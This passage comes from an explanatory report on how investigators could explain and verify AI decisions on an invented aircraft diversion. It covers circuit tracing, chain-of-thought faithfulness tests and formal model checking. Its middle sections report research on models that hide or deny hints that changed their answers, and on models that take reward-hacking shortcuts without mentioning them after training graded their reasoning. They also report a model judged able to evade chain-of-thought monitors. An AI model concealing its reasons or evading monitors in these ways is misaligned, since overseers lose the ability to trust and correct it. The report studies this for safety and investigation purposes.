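Which change counts as "smallest" depends on how the analyst measures distance. Improving the visibility from 3 km to 8 km might also get A accepted, but there is no natural scale for comparing a change of 5 km with one of 6 knots. An analyst should therefore report several counterfactuals and explain how the search weighed them. The search also needs limits on what it may change. Changing many pixels in an image too slightly for a human to notice can flip a network's answer, which is a valid counterfactual but would teach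 a pilot nothing.

A counterfactual search runs the program without following what happens inside it. The 1994 system Debrief worked in a similar way, by deleting facts and repeating the decision.

### Circuit tracing: following the calculation

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed a way to do that for language models. They first trained another network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of the calculation in every layer of the model. The transcoder has millions of units called features, but only about a hundred are active for each token, and many of these correspond to something a person can name, such as "Michael Jordan" or "a number ending in 6". Researchers label a feature mainly by reading texts that activate it.

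Researchers draw a graph for a given prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so they remove the weakest parts. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth while losing about 20 percent of the behaviour the graph explains.

One example is how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows one route estimating the sum while another works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. The routes combine near the end to give 95.

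The graph is only a hypothesis about the model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the model itself. The results supported the graph's broad structure better than its details. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the rough-size route stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98. As the graph predicted, the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed. The 8 looks like the result of adding 9 to 9. But when they reversed the features for "ends in 9", the model answered 91, whereas the same reasoning would give 92.

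In an inquiry, circuit tracing could show which intermediate steps led from the input to the decision. If the resulting graph has a "crosswind too strong" feature leading to the rejection of A, suppressing that feature should make the model more likely to choose A. If nothing changes, the claim is doubtful but may still be true. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that switching off a single feature usually had no effect, because other features had the same effect. Investigators would therefore have to suppress related features together.

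A claim about an internal step can also be wrong about when the step happened. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes two conditions Hanna and Ameisen set for saying that a model plans a rhyme. The model must represent the rhyming word before writing it, and that representation must affect what it writes. An investigator could apply the same conditions to a claim that a model had ruled out airport A before it began comparing fuel.

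### How much of the model do the circuits capture?

The transcoder never imitates the model perfectly. Researchers add the difference back into the graph as "error nodes", which affect later steps but which nobody can interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the graph reproduces the model's output exactly on that prompt only because the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoder missed. An exact match is therefore not evidence that the explanation is good.

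*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two other scores that researchers use. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through any error node. The completeness score is less strict. It measures how much of the influence entering each step comes from something other than an error node, and gives important steps more weight. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training transcoders, reports both scores for two small models.

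| Source | What it measured | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | One representative graph, 18-layer model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Average of 100 prompts | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The models and prompts differ, so the table is not a ranking. A replacement score of 0.61 means that 39 percent of the influence passes through at least one point that nobody can interpret.

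Results without the error nodes vary even more. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues built for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in half of their tests, which used prompts chosen because the model was right but not very confident. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a substitute for a model much smaller than today's leading ones matched the original on 98.7 percent of tokens, but on prompts written for that study's tasks. An investigator could not tell from either figure how well the method worked on a particular diversion.

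Circuits that people can understand tend to capture less of the model's behavior. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted in an earlier study had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the circuit alone performed as well as the whole model.

Some omissions matter more than the averages suggest. A language model uses attention to choose which earlier words to draw on, and Ameisen and colleagues' graphs take those choices as given. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph showed that it answered "B" because B was marked internally as correct, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. If a language-model agent had both weather reports in its prompt, the graph might clearly trace the rejection of A to the 38 knots in W1. It would not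 show why the model drew on W1 instead of W2, because that choice depends on attention.

The graphs also show only active features by default. If something suppressed a feature that normally represents "this report is out of date", the graph would leave out the most important fact about the decision.

Even a readable feature needs checking. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the 2018 idea to language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders, to extract features from trained models and from models with random weights. In many settings, standard measures of how easily the features could be explained gave similar scores for both, so a high score does not establish that a feature does anything useful in the model.

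Designers could instead build networks that are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested models in which most connections are absent. In a repeat test on fresh text, a sizeable share of their individual weights still had a meaning that people could state, compared with almost none in ordinary models. For an electronic crew member with a narrow job, building a sparse network may be better than explaining an ordinary one afterwards, if the sparse network performs well enough.

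### Cost, access and conflicting answers

An exact Shapley calculation must consider every combination of inputs. The 22 inputs of the smaller SafeOPS model allow about 4.2 million combinations, and the original 152 allow about 6 × 10⁴⁵, more than any computer could try. SHAP has a shortcut for decision trees, but for most other models it relies on approximations.

Most of the computing for circuit tracing happens before anyone traces a decision. Training a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B took *CLT-Forge*'s developers 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. After that, computing a graph takes a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). People then have to read the graph, which often has hundreds of nodes even after pruning. Most methods also explain only one token at a time, so a proposal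 of 40 tokens could need 40 graphs.

Investigators can calculate Shapley values and search for counterfactuals by running the model, without seeing inside it. Circuit tracing requires the model's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models whose weights anyone can download, but for a proprietary model an investigator would need the developer's co-operation.

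Like replay, every method needs the version of the network that was used on the flight. Once a model is updated, earlier findings describe the old version, as Barez and colleagues warn, and a transcoder trained on the old network may no longer fit the new one.

Barez and colleagues report that attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Changing the model can also change the explanation, even when the results stay much the same. SafeOPS built a neural network that predicted go-arounds about as well as its tree models at two miles. Temperature was among the network's five most important inputs at both Munich and Frankfurt, but was never in the top 20 for the tree models. The comparison is imperfect because the network received different inputs, covered a range of distances and needed another version of SHAP. Ground speed was usually important in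 both kinds of model, and the team reasonably put more trust in that finding.

Such disagreement leaves room to mislead a forum. After the invented diversion, a supplier of weather data could choose the stand-in that makes the crosswind look less important, or publish only the counterfactual about visibility, without stating anything false. As a safeguard, the manufacturer could commit to the methods, stand-ins and distance measure in its EXP-03 documents before the network enters service. Replaying the decision with W2 in place of W1 also avoids the dispute, because the score for A falls from 80 to 45 and the network accepts the airport, whichever input an attribution method ranks first.

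## Can a language model's stated reasons be trusted as its account?

Tracing a network's internal calculations takes time and often needs the developer's co-operation. A language model seems to offer an easier route because it can write its reasons in plain English. Suppose a language-model agent proposed airport B on the invented flight. Its log contains the sentence "Crosswind at A is 38 knots, above the limit of 35, so A is unsuitable", and when the pilot asks why it chose B, it gives much the same answer.

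Both statements look like the trace of a rule-based planner. But a language model generates a statement about its reasons the same way it generates any other text, so the statement may not describe what led to B.

Many engineers treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers whose models wrote out their reasoning presented that text as a way to interpret the model. Among the 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did.

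### Reasoning before the decision, explanation after it

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the text works as a kind of memory, and models solve many problems better with it. An explanation given afterwards is new text. The model may still have its earlier reasoning in the prompt when it writes the explanation, but unlike MYCIN, which had its history tree, it has no log of its internal calculations to consult.

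A chain of thought is faithful if the steps it sets out are the ones that led to the answer. A later explanation played no part in the decision, so it is faithful if the factors it names are the ones the decision depended on.

Anthropic's researchers found a clear example of an unfaithful explanation in 2025, when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. That method gives 95, but circuit tracing showed that the model had used two parallel routes instead. It had probably learned to describe addition from texts written by people, and to do addition separately. Someone who checked only whether the explanation made sense would have accepted it.

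A chain of thought can also mislead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen and a type of test for each.

| Problem | What it could look like on the invented flight | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model settles on B at once, then writes reasons for it | Add a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
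| Scaffolding | Writing the text helps the model calculate, but the words do not describe the calculation | Cut or alter the text, and see whether the answer changes as expected |
| Hidden code | The choice of words carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether the model does worse |

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered and reworded models' written reasoning. The models' answers depended heavily on that reasoning on some tasks and very little on others. The researchers found no sign that the exact wording carried hidden information. Larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks.

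### The hint experiment

Researchers have studied rationalisation most, usually with a version of this experiment:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint in those cases.

faithfulness rate = switches with the hint acknowledged / all switches to the hinted option

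Suppose an agent picks airport A in 200 test diversions. An engineer then adds the line "Operations would prefer B" to each prompt, and the agent switches to B in 60 of them. Its stated reasons mention the line in 15 of those 60, so its faithfulness rate is 25 percent. In the other 45, the logged reason is the wind, the fuel or the runway, and a reader would not suspect that the added line had changed the outcome.

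Miles Turpin and three colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that some of their prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others contained examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. Both influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that this rules out the simplest picture, in which the question leads to the reasoning, which alone determines the answer.

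Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the experiment to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. It used six kinds of hint:

- a user's opinion
- an earlier answer that the researchers had attributed to the model
- a black square beside the right option in a series of examples
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- a piece of grading code that gave the answer away
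- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 percent of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so an investigator should not take a long, careful-looking chain as a sign of honesty. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models deny having seen a hint that changed their answer.

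### Results from newer models

Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints based on an earlier answer (35.5 percent) or the user's opinion (53.9 percent). Both kinds of hint could easily arise in a cockpit, where an agent might stick to its previous proposal or favour the airport the captain mentioned first.

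Young also searched for words that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. Some of the gap may be because answers are shorter, and a keyword shows only that the model mentioned the hint, not that it admitted relying on it. Either way, the message on the pilot's screen would give an investigator a poor substitute for the chain of thought behind it.

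By this time, Anthropic had reported in the documents it publishes with new models that its hint tests no longer worked well, because the models rarely followed the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about an experiment run largely by Redwood Research's automated research software, disputes this. All 30 models tested, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, still followed some hints. The newer Claude models followed hints less often than the older ones, but Fable 5 followed more wrong hints than any other Claude model in the test.

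All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap came from the method, because a model could find the right answer by itself on a second try and be counted as having silently followed a correct hint. When the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help, the gap fell to 19 points but did not disappear for any model. Young cites a similar result for DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on a set of logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. This is mildly encouraging for accident investigators, who more often look for a bad influence than a good one.

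By contrast, OpenAI's models became less faithful. GPT-5 was fairly faithful, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed, and they followed wrong hints more often than most of the other models. However, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now show outsiders only a summary of their newest models' reasoning. The summary may omit a mention of a hint that was in the full reasoning, so the newest models' results are not directly comparable with those for older models.

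None of these percentages should go into a certification document as a property of the model. In most of these experiments, another language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and the result depends on which judge is used. When the researchers on the 30-model experiment gave the same transcripts to Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.8, Claude 3 Opus found far less faithfulness. They also could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. Similarly, Young's rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points across three ways of classifying the same cases.

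### Is an incomplete account unfaithful?

The hint experiment counts an omission as a failure, which some researchers think is too strict. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short text must leave out much of what happens in a network, so an account can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They found that, for some models, more than half of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

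The distinction is useful, but an omission can do as much damage as a false statement. In the invented flight, the agent's statement about the crosswind matches the old report. If an instruction to prefer B also influenced the choice, a pilot would want to know, because that instruction could be what needed correcting. Whether an omission matters depends on what the forum has to decide. An engineer looking for the cause needs to know every factor that changed the outcome, while a pilot checking the proposal mainly needs to know those that could make it unsafe.

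### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Reasoning text can be useful even if it is not a full account. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examines whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that the model uses for difficult work, rather than as an account of its thinking.

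METR gave models questions that they could not realistically answer without a clue. Some clues were simple enough to use immediately, but others had to be worked out. METR found that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it was using one.

On the invented flight, an agent that compared ten airports by distance, fuel, runway length and opening hours would probably have to write out some of the comparison. The step that went wrong was much easier. A model can determine that 38 is more than 35, or give more weight to the first weather report in its prompt, without writing anything. The log might therefore describe the fuel calculation well but be a poor guide to why the agent ignored the newer report.

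The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak and colleagues, recommends monitoring models' chains of thought alongside other safety methods, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go undetected. It also warns that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their design choices affect it. Its endorsers include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever.

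Both halves of that view have some practical support. After a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's own assessment was that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running, according to Davies and Bearman. But in September 2026 the company reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra can do many more tasks without any written reasoning, and has more control over what it writes when it does reason.

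OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade the company's monitors, though mainly when testers instruct them to try. OpenAI has seen no evidence of hidden codes in the text, and found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. A model can therefore behave better overall while its accounts of particular actions become less informative.

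Sometimes people cannot easily read a model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman describe how an OpenAI report on misaligned agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. An aircraft investigator given such a translation would also need the original, because the translator had to decide what it meant.

### What happens when developers grade the reasoning

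Developers can weaken this evidence by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a good grade without doing the task properly, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. The run was small, and no released model came from it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details.

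| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61 percent |
| Features of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26 percent |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2 to 36.4 percent |

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to their features in the solutions, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number taken without mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone monitoring only the language would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

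In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. But this evidence comes from one small run, and a larger one might show a stronger or weaker effect.

Other companies have made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of three models to grading in 8 percent of training episodes. OpenAI found similar accidents in its own training and judged them unlikely to have had substantial effects.

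The harm is hard to detect because the reasoning text is also what people would use to look for it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that developers might see bad behaviour and wrongly conclude that the model did not intend it. Intended and unintended bad behaviour need different repairs. If the agent on the invented flight failed to notice the newer weather report, engineers might change how the prompt displays reports. If it noticed the report but disregarded it to reach an outcome that training had rewarded, they would have to change the training.

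Grading only the final answer does not reliably produce honest reasoning either. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that standard training of this kind cut faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy held up. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, according to Young, such training improved faithfulness modestly before the gains levelled off. But when models learned through that training to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged this less than 2 percent of the time.

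A rule that rewards accounts for looking good could have the same effect as Google's penalty. Suppose a regulator approves diversion agents only if their reasoning shows that they checked the age of each weather report. A supplier could train its agent until "The weather report is current" appeared in every log. The training would reward writing that sentence as much as checking the report's time, and writing it is easier. The logs would look better, but the agent might still use a crosswind reading that was 50 minutes old.

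The regulator could test the behaviour instead, by giving the agent old and new reports and seeing which it uses. It could also ask the supplier not to base training rewards on the raw reasoning. The supplier could still train the agent to write clear messages for the pilot, as long as the log keeps those messages separate from the raw reasoning.

### Can a model report what is happening inside it?

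A model might give a poor account because nothing in its training rewarded a good one, or because it cannot detect what caused its answers. Researchers have begun to test the second possibility. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's calculations, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models sometimes named the concept, which they could not have read in the prompt, but in most trials they did not. These models therefore have some ability to detect what is happening in their own calculations, but it is too unreliable to use in an investigation.

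Other tests check whether a model's self-description matches its behavior. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and then ran them on the edited version. The edits worked more often for larger models, with a rise of 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. This is compatible with the 2023 finding that larger models were less faithful, because that study measured how far the answer depended on the written reasoning. A large model may rely less on its chain of thought and still be better at predicting what would change its answer.

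A model could pass this test without being able to observe its own workings. Anyone who knows the 35-knot limit could guess that lowering the crosswind at A to 10 knots would make most diversion agents choose A. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) account for such guesses by asking a second model to predict how the first will answer a set of altered questions, once with the first model's explanation and once without it.

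gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If the second model predicts 70 percent of the agent's choices from the original question and answer alone, and 82 percent when it also has the explanation, the explanation adds 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues applied the method to 18 leading models and found that explanations improved the predictions. An airline could run the same test before putting an agent into service, using altered diversion scenarios as the questions. A gain would show that the agent's explanations, in general, contain information about its behaviour, though any single explanation could still be wrong.

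Researchers are also trying to compare a model's stated reasoning directly with its internal state. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the internal state into words at each step of the reasoning and train a classifier to spot where this translation and the stated reasoning diverge. Like circuit tracing, this needs access to the model's weights.

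### Checking a stated reason

An investigator who can run the model can test a stated reason by replaying the decision with only the cited factor changed. Anthropic's alignment researchers investigate misbehaviour in a similar way. They treat the reasoning text with caution and look at how the behaviour changes in related runs or when they remove something.

Suppose the agent on the invented flight rejected A because of the 38-knot crosswind, and the logged prompt also contained the line "Operations would prefer B". The investigator runs the agent 100 times on each of four versions of the prompt. The results below are invented.

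| Crosswind at A | "Operations would prefer B" | Runs in which the agent chose B |
|---|---|---|
| 38 knots | Included | 96 |
| 28 knots | Included | 91 |
| 38 knots | Removed | 22 |
| 28 knots | Removed | 5 |

Lowering the crosswind to within the limit changed the result by only five runs in 100, which could be chance. Removing the line about operations changed it a great deal. The agent's stated reason was therefore a poor explanation of its choice, even though a 38-knot crosswind is a good reason to reject A. A more serious fault is that, without the line, the agent chose A in 78 of 100 runs (third row) even though the crosswind was above the landing limit.

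If the crosswind had been the real reason, the agent would have chosen B in most runs in the first and third rows and in few runs in the other two. If either factor alone had been enough, it would have chosen B in most runs in every row but the last. An investigator who changed one factor at a time would then have missed both factors, and Debrief could miss factors in the same way.

Before the rerun, the investigator has to change the crosswind everywhere it appears in the prompt, including in any summary, or the agent may use a copy that still gives 38 knots. The investigator also has to remove the old chain of thought so that the agent does not simply repeat its earlier conclusion. To test whether the agent relied on its written reasoning, the investigator can instead keep the original prompt and change a step in the reasoning.

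This check covers only the factors that someone thinks to change. The investigator could find the line about operations by removing parts of the prompt one at a time, because the line is in the log. But if the agent had learned during training to favour larger airports, and B was the larger one, the log would contain no line to remove. The investigator would have to guess that size mattered and test the agent on other pairs of airports.

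## What makes a decision justified, and who can check it?

An investigator who knows why a program chose airport B still has to decide whether it should have. The rule-based planner on the invented flight chose B because the crosswind it had stored for airport A, 38 knots, was above the 35-knot limit. To justify the choice, someone would also have to show that the planner had good grounds for adding 20 minutes to the flight.

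### The verdict on the diversion

Suppose the airline requires its aircraft to land with at least 1,500 kg of fuel, enough to circle for 30 minutes at 50 kg a minute. Landing at B would leave 1,900 kg, so the rules allowed it. Landing at A would leave 3,100 kg, and the crosswind there was 28 knots in the newer report, W2, which was within the limit, so the rules allowed A too. The planner had to pick the nearest airport that met both limits, which was A.

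An airline can learn very little about whether a decision was justified from the outcome of one diversion. Someone who judges by the outcome would have no complaint here, because the aircraft landed safely at B, but would have to call the same decision bad if the aircraft had hit a flock of birds on the approach. The airline can learn a lot more from the outcomes of 10,000 diversions, because luck tends to even out.

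Judging a decision by the rules removes luck from the verdict, since choosing B kept the fuel reserve whatever happened on the approach. But it shows only that B was an acceptable destination. A planner that picked airports at random would pass the same test whenever it picked a legal one, so passing doesn't show whether the reason for rejecting A was sound.

A fairer question is whether the decision was right given the information available at the time, but the answer depends on whether W2 counts as available. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) quotes a British flight rule that suggests a sensible standard. The rule restricts flights to airports that the crew cannot contact by radio, and it refers to the weather reports that are "reasonably practicable" for the commander to obtain.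 W2 easily meets that standard because it had been on board for almost 14 minutes, even though the planner's designers had not arranged for the planner to read it.

B was therefore an acceptable destination, but the planner's reason did not justify choosing it. The pilot's acceptance and any legal blame each need to be judged separately. The screen did not show the age of the report, and a pilot with good reason to trust the planner could reasonably accept an unsound proposal.

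Reviewers also have to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. Suppose a third report had arrived at 14:45, giving a crosswind of only 15 knots at A. A reviewer who had read it might feel that the crew should have seen the wind easing, although nobody on board could have read it at 14:32. One precaution is to give reviewers the log only up to the moment of the decision and not tell them how the flight ended. They could still make the criticism about W2, because it arrived at 14:18 and would be in that log.

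### Proving that an agent follows the rules

Where the rules are explicit, a computer can check an agent's decisions against them before the aircraft ever flies. Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tried this with a belief-desire-intention agent that controlled a simplified unmanned aircraft. They translated three of Britain's Rules of the Air into temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "eventually". The rule against taxiing without permission became, in words:

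always (agent believes it is taxiing → agent believes it has clearance to taxi)

A program called a model checker then follows every path the agent could take. Where events could go more than one way, such as a controller granting or refusing clearance, it tries each possibility. If the condition fails on any path, the checker reports the steps that led to the failure. Otherwise, the researchers have a proof that the condition holds on every path in the model, including flights nobody would have thought to test.

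The researchers tested the checker by planting an error involving two rules that can conflict. An aircraft that meets another head-on must turn right, but near an airfield it must normally turn left. The agent should put avoiding the collision first. The checker detected that, with the planted error, the agent would have started to turn right and then turned left to navigate.

They also considered a case in which obeying the rule would be dangerous. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right could cause a collision. The researchers gave the agent plans for turning left in this situation. These plans broke the rule as first translated, so the researchers rewrote the translation to allow the exception. Pilots would call turning left here airmanship, the good judgement they expect of each other beyond the written rules. But an agent with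 only the original rule could not have worked out the exception, because its code would lack the reason for the rule. XPLAIN was meant to fill that gap, and without the reason in the code, people have to foresee each exception and write it in.

The 2014 study extended the method to 23 properties, some drawn from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about airmanship. For instance, the agent had to check its fuel before taxiing and plan a new route when a notice closed the airspace ahead.

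For these proofs, Webster and colleagues assumed that the sensors were accurate, that the fuel system did not report old readings, and that the separate route planner returned valid routes. The 2014 study cites the same team's *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which adds probabilities to the model, as a way to handle sensors that are sometimes wrong. Most of the properties concern what the agent believes, whether or not it is true. A diversion planner could be proved never to select an airport where it believes the crosswind is above the limit, and still reject A because of an old report.

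One error that nobody had planted resembled the fault on the invented flight. The agent was supposed to delete each fuel reading eventually, so that an old reading could not remain beside a new one. The checker took less than six minutes to find that this did not always happen. The agent received fuel readings at three points in the mission but deleted them at only two, so it might have approved a route based on fuel the aircraft no longer had. The error had not shown up in simulated flights because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. The researchers added one instruction and ran the check again, which took almost two hours and found nothing wrong.

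Checking a similar property might have exposed the planner's old weather snapshot. The property would need a deadline, because a planner that updated its weather data an hour late would still satisfy "eventually". Webster and colleagues note that some model checkers can enforce a time limit, such as five seconds.

A proof also depends on how closely the model matches the real aircraft. To check the rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart, the team built a model with explicit positions and speeds. They varied the collision sensor's range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the rule held every time. With the longest range, though, the two aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model but within 820 feet in a more detailed flight simulator. The modelled aircraft could avoid the other more easily because it changed heading instantly. A realistic turn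 rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, which was still higher than the simulator's. If the margin above 500 feet had been smaller, the team could have proved the rule in the model even though the aircraft broke it in the simulator.

Translating the rules is difficult too. The Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes formalising them all as impractical, partly because some passages have more than one reading. Even a short rule can change meaning in translation. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) turns a safety code for model aircraft into logic. The code forbids flying in a "careless or reckless manner", and one line of the program infers this from a history of violations. A computer can look up that history, but it doesn't show how someone is flying today.

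In principle, a regulator would not have to rely on the manufacturer, because anyone with the agent's code, the model and the translated rules could rerun the proof. Pilots could help to check the translations. The regulator would also need evidence that the model checker works properly, which Webster and colleagues say their tool still lacked. According to *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), the number of situations to search can become unmanageably large unless people write the model and choose the properties with care.

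A regulator needs more than a successful proof. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls this kind of rule check necessary but not sufficient for confidence in an autonomous aircraft.

### Confidence and operating limits

EASA's Concept Paper adds checks that run while the system is in use. Under objective EXP-04, the system should be able to indicate a confidence level for its output, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty. Objectives EXP-05 to EXP-07 cover the automatic checks on inputs, outputs and confidence. EASA also wants the results of these checks recorded. These objectives are likely to influence the binding rules, because EASA is basing its rulemaking on the paper.

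The designer's test results support the system's decisions while it stays within its limits. Outside those limits, a decision may still be right, but the tests are no longer a good reason to believe so.

Under EXP-05, the system should monitor the distribution of its inputs as well as their range. Suppose the planner accepts weather reports up to an hour old, and 3 percent of the reports in its test data were more than 40 minutes old. If that share rises to 20 percent in service, every report may still be within the limit, but the planner is working in conditions its designers hardly tested.

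A system's stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, which usually means that it matches how often the system is right. Of all the predictions the system makes with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be correct. In a passage on surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slower simulations, EASA gives a circular definition, describing a calibrated model as one that "produces calibrated probabilities".

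In an invented example, the planner states its confidence each time it rules out an airport because of the wind. The airline later checks whether the crosswind was above the limit when the aircraft would have landed.

| Stated confidence | Airports ruled out | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 50 | 31 | 62 percent |
| 80 percent | 100 | 79 | 79 percent |
| 95 percent | 200 | 164 | 82 percent |

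The planner is well calibrated in the first two rows but overconfident in the third, where it should have made about 10 mistakes and made 36. The airline then sorts those 200 cases by the age of the weather report. The planner was right in 143 of 150 cases (95 percent) when the report was less than 30 minutes old, but in only 21 of 50 (42 percent) when it was older. A pilot who saw "95 percent" beside the rejection of A would have had little reason to question it, but one who saw "42 percent" would have had good reason to open the weather page.

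Well-calibrated figures can still be uninformative. The planner was right in 274 of the 350 cases, or 78 percent. If it had stated 78 percent every time, it would have been calibrated over the whole set, but pilots could not have told a strong case from a weak one.

The airline or the manufacturer has to check whether the system's stated confidence is accurate, because the check requires hundreds of decisions. A pilot or an investigator with one flight to examine cannot tell whether "95 percent" was accurate. The recorded figure still helps in a review, since the system produced it before anyone knew the outcome and hindsight could not have affected it.

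### Arguing that the system is fit for its task

Before a system enters service, its manufacturer can write an assurance case that sets out the reasons for relying on it. An assurance case consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. For the diversion assistant, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe to use for proposing airports to a two-pilot crew on a particular type of aircraft. The argument would divide this claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence.

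| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption behind the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps to the fuel and crosswind limits | A model-checking proof | The figures it receives are correct and current |
| It uses the latest weather on board | Tests with late and out-of-order reports | The tests cover the kinds of delay that occur in service |
| It warns the crew when it is unsure | Calibration results from simulated diversions | The simulated diversions resemble real ones |

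The argument also needs a reason why these three claims are enough to establish the main one. A critic could reasonably object that they are not, because they do not cover whether pilots notice the warnings.

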